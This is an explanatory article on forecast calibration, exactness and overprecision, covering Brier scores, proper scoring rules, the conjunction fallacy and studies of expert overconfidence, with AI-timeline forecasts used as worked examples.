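# Calibrated forecasts and overconfident predictions: how experts should state what they expect, and how this is disputed for AI

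## What makes a forecast calibrated, exact or confident

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and statisticians, psychologists and intelligence agencies later applied it to questions where the past is a poorer guide, such as wars, elections and new technology. Calibration matters wherever people act on an expert's forecast, because the expert can be wrong about how sure to be as well as about the outcome, and the two errors need different remedies.

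One forecaster might say there is an 80% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will first be able to do every office job sometime between 2029 and 2055. Another might say this will first happen in 2031. In everyday speech, people would call the second forecast more "precise" or more "confident" without distinguishing between the two.

Exactness is how much a claim rules out. The named year rules out every year but one, while the range leaves 27 years open. Stated confidence is the probability the speaker attaches to the claim, in numbers or in words. The range was given 80%. The named year was given no figure, only a flat "will", which most listeners would hear as near-certainty. Fineness is how small the steps are on the scale the speaker uses for the probability, so 83% is finer than 80%, and both are finer than "likely". A claim can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

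| Statement | Exactness | Stated confidence | Fineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will do every office job one day, no question." | Very low | Total | No number |
| "It will happen in 2031." | High | Near-total, by its tone | No number |
| "My best single guess is 2031, and I give that year 8%." | High | Low | Fine |
| "It will probably happen in the 2030s." | Middling | Moderate | Coarse |
| "There is a 62% chance that it happens before 2060." | Low | Moderate | Fine |

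It is easy to mistake a figure such as 62% for exactness. The speaker is reporting a degree of confidence in small steps, while the claim itself, "before 2060", still leaves decades open. (Whether steps that small carry any information is a separate matter.)

### Stating a forecast so that others can check it

A probability forecast gives an event a probability between 0% and 100%, or divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. Forecasters use numbers because words mislead. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the American joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The writer of the chiefs' report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought the phrase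 meant better odds than that.

A checkable forecast also needs a settling rule, a test fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, lists this first among the marks of a good prediction in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017): once the time has passed, everyone should agree on whether the thing happened. Such a rule needs careful wording. When organisers of a forecasting tournament in 2011 wanted to ask whether Silvio Berlusconi would fall from power in Italy, their question was whether he would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012". Neither of the statements about office jobs would pass. Two people could disagree in 2031 about who had been right, because the statements don't specify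 whether a surgeon's paperwork counts as an office job, or whether the AI must do the work more cheaply than a person or only as well.

Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that anyone can assign a probability to an event that will happen only once, because there are no similar cases to count. The usual reply is that the probability expresses a degree of belief, and that the cases to count can be the forecaster's own predictions. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a test that takes all the days on which a forecaster gave rain a certain probability and measures the share on which it rained. This test does not require repeated trials under constant conditions, so one can also collect all the events to which a political forecaster gave 70%, such as a coup and a trade deal, and count how many happened.

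Calibration is therefore a property of a person or a method over many forecasts. Critch, a researcher and former stock trader, says in the Future of Life Institute interview that a reader can tell from a single prediction whether it has a probability and a rule for settling it, but not whether it is calibrated.

### The Brier score and its parts

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without checking that day's weather. This person lacks discrimination (called resolution in the scoring literature), the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes calibration as appropriate humility and discrimination as appropriate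 decisiveness.

The most common measure of both together comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice these figures for a yes-or-no question. The tournament studies by Mellers and colleagues use Brier's original scale, so their scores can be compared directly only with others on that scale.

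Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the base rate

Forecasts are first grouped by the probability stated. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, or base rate, weighted the same way. The last term, the base rate times one minus the base rate, measures how hard the questions were, which the forecaster can't control.

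Suppose that four forecasters, A, B, C and D, judge the same 20 events, of which 14 happen. The base rate is 0.7, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four. A says 70% for every event, and B says 100%. C sorts the events into two groups of ten, saying 90% for each event in the first group, of which nine happen, and 50% for each in the second, of which five happen. D uses the same groups but exaggerates the difference between them, saying 100% for the first and 30% for the second.

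| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty of the base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C scores 0.04 better for discrimination because C's forecasts give the listener more information. B separates the events no better than A does, and scores 0.09 worse only because B said 100% where 70% was right. D is badly calibrated but still scores better than A, because D can tell the more likely events from the others.

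B and D also differ in what correcting their numbers afterwards can achieve. Siegert proves in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the calibration error is exactly how much a forecaster's Brier score would fall if each stated probability were replaced with the share of events that happened at that probability. This correction turns D's forecasts into C's, but it only turns B's into A's, because B gave every event the same probability and relabelling can't separate them. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can, in principle, always repair calibration but cannot add discrimination.

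Correcting forecasts this way requires a long record. If a forecaster uses a different probability for nearly every event, most groups contain only one event. The observed share in those groups is then 0 or 1, and the corrected forecasts look perfect regardless of the forecaster's skill. Analysts therefore group similar probabilities together. Mellers and colleagues used steps of about five percentage points and had tens of thousands of forecasts. They found that the best forecasters in their tournament, the top 2% from the previous year, were better calibrated than the rest, but that much of their lead came from discrimination.

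The base-rate term depends only on the events, so scores for different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. Rain is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson, so a mediocre forecaster in Tucson may score better than a good one in Philadelphia.

### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they thought. Statisticians now call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

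The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q and states p. With chance q the event happens and costs (1 − p)²; with chance 1 − q it does not and costs p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from stating 70%, 0.25 from stating 50%, and 0.30 from stating 100%.

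The rule rewards honest forecasts because it squares the gap between probability and outcome. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same person would expect 0.42 from honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so they would do best to report every belief above 50% as a certainty. That rule would train forecasters to talk like B, though it looks just as reasonable at first sight. Brier remarked that under his own rule, a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

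Proper rules still differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than Brier's rule does, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was 0%. Mellers and colleagues found that their main results held under both the logarithmic rule and a more lenient one.

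### As sharp as calibration allows

When the forecast concerns a quantity or a date, the forecaster spreads probability over many values. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) call a narrow spread sharp. Of two ranges that both claim 80% probability, the narrower is sharper and more exact. They propose that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can increase it by narrowing the ranges. Calibration also depends on the outcomes, and it limits how narrow the ranges should be. Experts whose ranges are narrower than calibration allows show what psychologists call overprecision.

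Their simulation illustrates this with temperature-like numbers. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws a "current state of the atmosphere" and then an outcome that scatters around it. An ideal forecaster sees the current state and centres the forecast on it. A climatological forecaster ignores it and always issues the long-run average with the long-run spread. Both pass the standard check, which tests whether a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast's probability. But the climatological forecaster's ranges are about 41% wider, so anyone making a decision would prefer the ideal forecaster's.

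Another forecaster in the simulation hands each forecast at random to one of three students. The first always aims too high, the second always aims too low, and the third makes the range too wide. Every forecast is faulty, but over the 10,000 rounds the faults cancel out and the record looks almost perfectly calibrated. A good calibration record is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a forecaster is good, which is a reason to check sharpness and a proper score as well.

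Forecasts of when something will happen have their own summary figures. For example, a forecaster might give AI a 10% chance of doing every office job by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and a 90% chance by the end of 2055, with no single year more likely than 2030, at 8%.

- The median year is 2034, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.
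- The modal year is 2030, the single year that the forecaster thinks likeliest.
- The 80% range runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2055, between the points that the forecaster thinks 10% and 90% likely to have been reached.

All of these describe the same belief. The modal year comes before the median because the probability is concentrated early and then declines over decades. A newspaper that printed "expert predicts 2030" would be reporting a year that the expert thinks is 92% likely to be wrong. The last 10% covers both "after 2055" and "never". Someone who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median year. Dawid's test also applies to ranges. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time.

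### What one failure can show

A calibrated forecaster who says 80% will be wrong one time in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Even 20 forecasts at 80% may not be enough to judge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss four on average, but would miss seven or more about 9% of the time. Ten or more misses would be hard to attribute to chance, with a probability of roughly 0.3%. These figures assume that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts that all rest on one assumption about AI will tend to succeed or fail together, and may provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

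A single question can mislead about who forecasts better, as a case from the tournament shows. In September 2011 forecasters had to say whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them began at about 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. Over the tournament as a whole, however, training and teamwork both made forecasts more accurate.

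Certainty is different because everything to which a calibrated forecaster gives 100% must happen, so one failure breaks the match, however many other forecasts come true. People claim certainty more often than they should. When the forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study said 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, which is B's record in the example above. This rose to about 90% in the last fifth of a question's life. The researchers attributed this overconfidence to a failure to update old forecasts.

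The speaker who said flatly that AI would do every office job in 2031 is harder to judge than either. If the speaker was certain, they will be wrong if 2031 ends without this happening. But they may have meant only that 2031 was the most likely year, with a probability of 8%, in which case they expected that it probably wouldn't happen that year. The listener cannot tell which the speaker meant, and by 2032 the speaker will have a strong reason to say they meant the second.

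## Why a more exact claim is less likely to be true

Nobody can consistently think AI is more likely to first do every office job in 2031 than between 2029 and 2055, because the range includes 2031. How much less likely the single year is depends on how widely the forecaster's belief is spread over the years, and for new technology the difference is often large. Narrowing a range makes a claim more exact but less likely to be true, and so does adding details that must also come true.

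### Narrowing the range

Suppose a forecaster thinks that some technology is 50% likely to arrive within six years, but could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. A lognormal distribution can express this kind of belief. It is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, so it treats doubling and halving alike: this forecaster gives about 24% to a wait of more than twelve years and the same to a wait of less than three. A number called sigma (σ) sets the width of the curve. If the median is m years, then

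peak = m × e^(−σ²)

80% range = m × e^(−1.28σ) to m × e^(1.28σ)

where e is about 2.72. With m = 6 and σ = 1, the peak lies at about 2.2 years, and the 80% range runs from about 1.7 to 21.6 years.

| Claim about when the technology arrives | Length of the period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.7 and 21.6 years from now | 20 years | 80% |
| Between 3.1 and 11.8 years from now | 9 years | 50% |
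| Within half a year of the peak | 1 year | 11% |
| Within half a year of the median | 1 year | 7% |
| In the month around the peak | 1 month | 0.9% |

Every row describes the same belief. Even a forecaster who names the year around the peak, which is about the best single year to choose, should expect to be wrong 89% of the time.

The errors will also tend to be in the same direction. The technology has only a 16% chance of arriving before the peak. It has a 10% chance of arriving before the one-year window opens and a 79% chance of arriving after it closes. Forecasters who always name the peak of a curve lopsided in this way will therefore usually name a date that is too early, even if their curves are perfectly calibrated.

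Better evidence would justify a narrower curve. If the forecaster learned enough to cut sigma to 0.3 and kept the same median, the 80% range would shrink to 4.1–8.8 years. The year around the new peak would then have a probability of about 23%, twice as much as before, but a forecast that named that year would still probably be wrong.

### Adding details

A forecaster can also make a claim more exact by describing how the event will come about. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so it can never exceed the probability of either one alone. Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule. If a forecast consists of ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step is only 80% likely, the probability falls to about 11%.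 For the whole sequence to be 90% likely, each step would need to be about 99% likely.

Early steps in a forecast often make later ones more likely, so someone who multiplies ten separate guesses without allowing for this will get too low a figure. The product also applies only to the full sequence. The final event may come about in other ways, so a forecaster could reasonably give a detailed AI scenario a 5% chance of happening as written and its ending a 60% chance.

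People accept the conjunction rule when they see it stated, but they often break it when the details make a good story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, also in 1983. Both groups chose from nine probabilities, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

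The geometric mean of the answers, which limits the effect of a few very high ones, was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The forecasters thus gave more than three times the probability to the combined story, which included that same break. The researchers found the same pattern with two other pairs.

| Event | Who judged it | Event alone | With a stated cause |
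|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: sharp price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: earthquake in California) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The size of these gaps should be interpreted with some caution. The lowest options on the scale were "less than 0.01%", 0.1% and 0.5%, so the gap in the diplomatic question is roughly one step. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce this error, and noted that the results cannot show how common it is in general.

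Each group saw only one statement, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nothing prompted the first group to read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion". A better objection than misreading is that no individual forecaster broke the rule. Those who read about Poland had received a useful reminder of how a break might happen, and the others may just have failed to think of it. On this view, the experiment shows a lack of imagination, and the lower estimate was the mistaken one.

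That may well explain part of the result, but it cannot explain the errors people made when they judged both statements themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave the second group a higher figure, although everyone in it also belongs to the first. In a similar question about one man, Mr F., 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age applied instead to an unrelated man, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks had apparently misled many of the students.

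Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgment raises the second. For example, a break in relations seems fairly likely once one imagines an invasion of Poland. To reduce the error, they asked students how many of 100 men fell into each group. Only 25% then made the error, and only 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A reader of a detailed forecast can do something similar by putting a probability on each step before judging the whole.

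The same habit affects how people judge plans. A plan with ten necessary steps looks sound because each step is likely to succeed, but the plan fails if any step fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, the plan has about a 65% chance of failing.

### What exactness buys

If probability were all that mattered, the best forecast would be that something will happen at some point. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), drew the opposite conclusion for science. The more a statement asserts, the less probable it is, and scientists want theories that assert a great deal, so "a high probability cannot be one of the aims of science". Popper illustrated this with a weather forecast. Let a be "it will rain on Friday" and b be "it will be fine on Saturday". Writing Ct for the content of a statement and p for its probability,

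Ct(a) ≤ Ct(a and b) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(a and b) ≤ p(b)

The inequalities point in opposite directions, so a claim's probability falls as its content rises. The forecast for both days rules out more weather outcomes than the forecast for Friday alone, so it can turn out wrong in more ways.

When a claim holds up, people learn more from it if it was easier to refute. The lognormal curve gives an 11% chance that the technology will arrive in the one-year window around the curve's peak. Suppose a rival forecaster has a theory that gives 80%. If the technology arrives in that window, an observer who was undecided between the two forecasts should favour the rival's theory by about 7 to 1 (80 against 11). If the window passes without it, the observer should favour the lognormal forecast by more than 4 to 1 (89 against 20). Either way, the observer learns a good deal within three years. If both forecasters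 had said only that the technology would arrive within 50 years, which is 98% likely under the lognormal curve, its arrival would have shown almost nothing about which of them understood the matter better.

However, Popper's argument needs adjusting for forecasts. A scientist can propose a bold theory to test it, without believing it is true. People who ask for a forecast usually have to act before the outcome is known, so they need to know how likely the forecast is to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman add that a hypothesis is valuable only if it could be refuted but is not nearly certain to be.

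Exact forecasts are also easier to plan around, even when they are unlikely to come true. In *The Foresight Paradox*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2011) compares the forecast that "the next decade will see continued economic disruption" with one that the eurozone will collapse in the summer of 2013 and that many of its members will temporarily adopt the dollar. The first is very likely to be true but gives a company little to plan for. Cascio wrote that the second would almost certainly not happen as described, and it didn't, but a finance department could have used it to work out what it would need if the euro failed. The forecast would have done harm only if the company had moved all its money because of it.

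### Accuracy against informativeness

Tversky and Kahneman propose that an uncertain speaker in ordinary conversation might choose the statement with the highest expected value, which is how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. By this measure, "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" can be a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%", even though the wider range is more likely to contain the answer.

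The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied how people actually make this trade-off. Their early paper, Yaniv and Foster (1990), *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, gives the example of two men who both arrive at a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to come at "5:00 pm" and Bill at "fivish". John seems later, because he had committed himself to a more exact time. Yaniv and Foster therefore measure an error relative to the width that the speaker claimed:

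relative error = (true value − midpoint of the range) ÷ width of the range

A range contains the true value when its midpoint is no more than half the range's width away from that value. Widening a range around the same midpoint makes it more likely to contain the true value but less informative. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model that adds a penalty for width to a penalty for error relative to width.

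*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a study in which participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". After learning that the answer was 159, 90% preferred "140 to 150", although only the wider range contained the answer. The narrow range missed by a small amount for its width, and the wide one was almost useless. The narrow range's relative error, which is the distance from its midpoint to the answer divided by its width, was 1.4. The paper's model implies that the preference for narrow ranges has limits. An estimate of "130 to 132" has a relative error of 14, because it is both wrong and very exact, and a listener might well rate it below "120 to 140", which is also wrong.

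The wording of the question also matters. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% probability to a distance of 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B gave 90% to a distance of 2 to 9 km. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, and rated how correct each geologist had been from 1 to 7. B scored about 6 in every case, and A scored between 2.6 and 3.9, although A's relative error was at most 1.2, smaller than that of the United Nations estimate that people had preferred. But B's range was still informative, at only a little over twice the width of A's, whereas "50 to 300" was 25 times as wide as the United Nations estimate. Participants were also rating how correct the forecasts were, which is a narrower question than which is better. People seem to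 forgive a narrow miss when the alternative is nearly uninformative, and much less when they are judging who was right.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people each. The first group chose how exact to be, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second gave ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 95% of the time, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The ranges contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the first group's, despite the 95% target.

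Yaniv and Foster argue that people use the width of a range to signal roughly how large an error to expect. Read that way, the answers were quite informative. Within each person's answers, the average correlation between the width of the range and the size of the error was between 0.71 and 0.82, and the typical error was about as large as the width of the range or somewhat smaller. In the casual group, people who answered in decades were often wrong by ten years but hardly ever by a hundred. As 95% ranges, however, the answers were far too narrow. The median person in the 95% group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to include the true answer 95% of the time. A guess that the United States had 200 to 260 million people, for example, would have to run from below zero to 740 million. Students who saw such figures in class objected that the corrected ranges would be worthless.

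They had a point, but it does not justify the figure of 95%. A person who wants to say "200 to 260 million" can call it a rough guess or give it a probability of 45%. Yaniv and Foster also explain why speakers may lean towards exact answers. Listeners can reward an informative answer as soon as they hear it, but they can't penalise an inaccurate one until the truth is known. For a forecast about AI in the 2030s, that could take many years.

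People also give exact answers when they know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how exact to make their answers and found that those with little knowledge often gave answers more exact than their own confidence justified, apparently because an answer they could be sure of would have been too vague to give. They could avoid this when they were allowed to say "don't know". Forecasters often lack that option, especially when an interviewer has asked for a year.

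### Stating an exact claim without overconfidence

The two geologists show that an expert can make a more exact claim without being overconfident, provided they lower their confidence to match. A's range was less than half as wide as B's, but A also claimed much less confidence. A single bell curve fits both forecasts almost perfectly, so the two could have held the same belief. A would have been overconfident only if A had claimed B's 90% confidence for the range of 4 to 7 km.

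A forecaster may name only the most likely year and leave out its probability, as the speaker who said flatly "2031" did. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) argue in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* that people often use a guess to summarise everything they believe about a question. Suppose someone gives Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be true than "Germany", but it is a worse guess because it wrongly suggests that Italy is more likely to win than France.

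A year on its own is a poor summary of a forecast, though, because very different forecasts can have the same most likely year. The lognormal curve with a median of six years peaks at 2.2 years. So does one with a median of 2.3 years and a sigma of 0.2, but its 80% range is only 1.8 to 3.0 years. Both forecasters could say "a little over two years from now", even though the first thinks there is an even chance that the wait will be more than six years. Adding "and I give that year 11%" would tell the listener which forecast is meant. It would also give the forecaster a better expected score, since someone who believes in that 11% expects a Brier score of about 0.10 from stating it and 0.57 from stating 80% to sound more decisive.

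## Why experts give ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, and only one of them makes ranges too narrow. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call it overprecision, which means being surer that one's belief is accurate than one's record warrants. Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chances too highly, and overplacement means wrongly ranking oneself above other people.

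These errors need not occur together. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) describe someone who is sure they scored below 60% on an exam and came last, when they actually scored 75%, around the class average. This person underestimated their score and ranked themselves too low, but was still overprecise because they were sure of something false. An expert can also be modest about their talent and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

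Difficulty pushes overestimation and overplacement in opposite directions. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. Each student has a rough sense of how badly they did and might guess that they scored 3. They know less about how the others did, so they guess closer to the original 5 for them, perhaps 4. They have overestimated their own score and wrongly concluded that they did worse than average. On an easy quiz, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy show that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, predicts this pattern even for people with no vanity. But poor information does not by itself explain overprecision, because someone who knows they have little to go on should give a wide range, and researchers rarely find ranges that are too wide.

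### Counting the hits

In many studies of overconfidence, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are. Someone who is too sure has both overestimated their performance and been overprecise, so researchers cannot separate the two errors from these responses.

In the usual test of overprecision, participants estimate a series of quantities, such as the length of the Nile, by giving ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value. The hit rate is the share of ranges that do contain it. A calibrated person who answers 40 questions should miss about four. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that 90% ranges in earlier studies typically contained the answer only 30% to 60% of the time.

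A low hit rate is evidence of overprecision only if the forecaster stated a higher confidence. Fujiyama (2018), in *How (Over) Confident Are Financial Analysts?*, summarises a study of 205,664 forecasts of company earnings. Actual earnings fell between an analyst's lowest and highest forecasts for a company about 40% of the time. But the analysts never said how likely earnings were to fall within that range, so the hit rate alone cannot show that they were too sure.

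### What expertise changes

McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. When the answer was a percentage, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, the experts' ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that chance could explain.

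The experts in this study did know more than the novices, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. That raises the hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowers it. If an expert's typical error is half a novice's and the expert's ranges are half as wide, their ranges will contain the truth equally often.

The experts did somewhat better when the answer was a quantity, with a hit rate of 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was because the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for the IT questions, whose true values averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. Neither group had to estimate such facts in its daily work, so the experiment tested knowledge of a field rather than practice at forecasting.

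People overestimate how often experts' ranges contain the right answer. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students and asked them to predict the hit rates. The students predicted 48% for the novices, which was close, and 75% for the experts. They also overestimated the experts when the experts were students like themselves.

### The record of professionals

Professionals who estimate quantities in their own fields do little better. McKenzie and colleagues review several earlier studies, including Russo and Schoemaker's study of people in advertising, the oil industry and money management. In another, Önkal and colleagues compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs. The professionals tended to make better single-figure predictions, but their hit rates were no higher. The largest study of company executives is *Managerial Miscalibration*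 (2013), for which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from American finance chiefs over ten years.

| Who judged | What they judged | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, oil and money managers | Quantities in their own fields | 90% or 95% | Typically 40–60% |
| Currency professionals and amateurs | Exchange rates a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
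| Finance chiefs | Stock market return over the next year | 80% | 36% |
| Auditors | Account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors whom Tomassini and colleagues studied in 1982 are the exception, since their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. But the researchers had given them detailed training and let them revise their answers, which may explain the result better than their profession does.

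Such errors can be expensive. Russo and Schoemaker describe a leading American manufacturer that based the capacity of a new factory on its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

Economists show the same overconfidence when someone else sets the ranges. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia divides the possible values of, say, inflation into fixed bands such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. Forecasters put a probability on each band, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They can still be overconfident by putting too much probability on a band. Campbell and Moore (2024) examined 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, dating back to 1968. The economists were on average 53% confident of being right but were right 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident, they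 were right about two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), reports that the forecasts showed little sign of optimism, so wishful thinking is unlikely to be the cause.

Forecasters seem to be more overconfident when they look further ahead. The economist Marco Del Negro analysed the same survey from 1982 to 2022 and found that forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two ahead (Axios, *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024).

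The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern in politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered more than 27,000 predictions of world events from experts, according to Macmillan Learning's *Economic Hindsight*. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in the experts' own fields, and only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. Because these two sets of forecasts differ in both time span and field, comparing them doesn't show which mattered more. But Tetlock also found that people who claimed expertise in a field were no more accurate at forecasting it than people from outside it, so the specialists had little reason to be more confident.

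### What quick feedback changes

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals whose confidence fits their accuracy. Moore and colleagues found a similar match among volunteers in the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues had studied. Moore's team analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, made by 2,860 people over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in their answers and were right 63.3% of the time. They were worst calibrated when they claimed certainty, which they did in 7.8% of their forecasts. Only 84% of those forecasts came true. As a group, the forecasters also rated their own expertise too low. In the second year, they said which fifth of the group they belonged to, from 1 (least expert) to 5 (most expert). Their answers averaged 2.44, whereas accurate answers would have averaged 3.

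Experts can easily notice that their ranges are too narrow when they learn soon and clearly whether they were right. If only half of an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth, the expert has an 83% chance of missing at least four times in ten independent forecasts, whereas a calibrated expert has about a 1% chance. Ten outcomes are therefore usually enough to reveal the problem. Someone who forecasts the next day's temperature every day will have ten outcomes within two weeks, but someone who forecasts decades ahead may never have that many.

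Experience without such feedback may only make people surer. Prims and Moore cite research that found police officers grow more confident in their ability to detect lies over their careers. An officer might learn from a trial whether a suspect lied, but the verdict can come years after the arrest and may have little to do with what the suspect said then. In their first study, Prims and Moore had 183 people guess strangers' weights from photographs. Older participants were no more accurate, but they were somewhat surer about how others had scored. The correlation with age was weak (0.16), and in later studies it did not appear when participants gave ranges.

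However, the tournament does not prove that feedback was the cause. Its forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Simply knowing that someone will score their forecasts may make people more careful. Moore and colleagues think this probably helped, but they scored everyone, so they could not test it.

### Too few possibilities, and rewards for sounding sure

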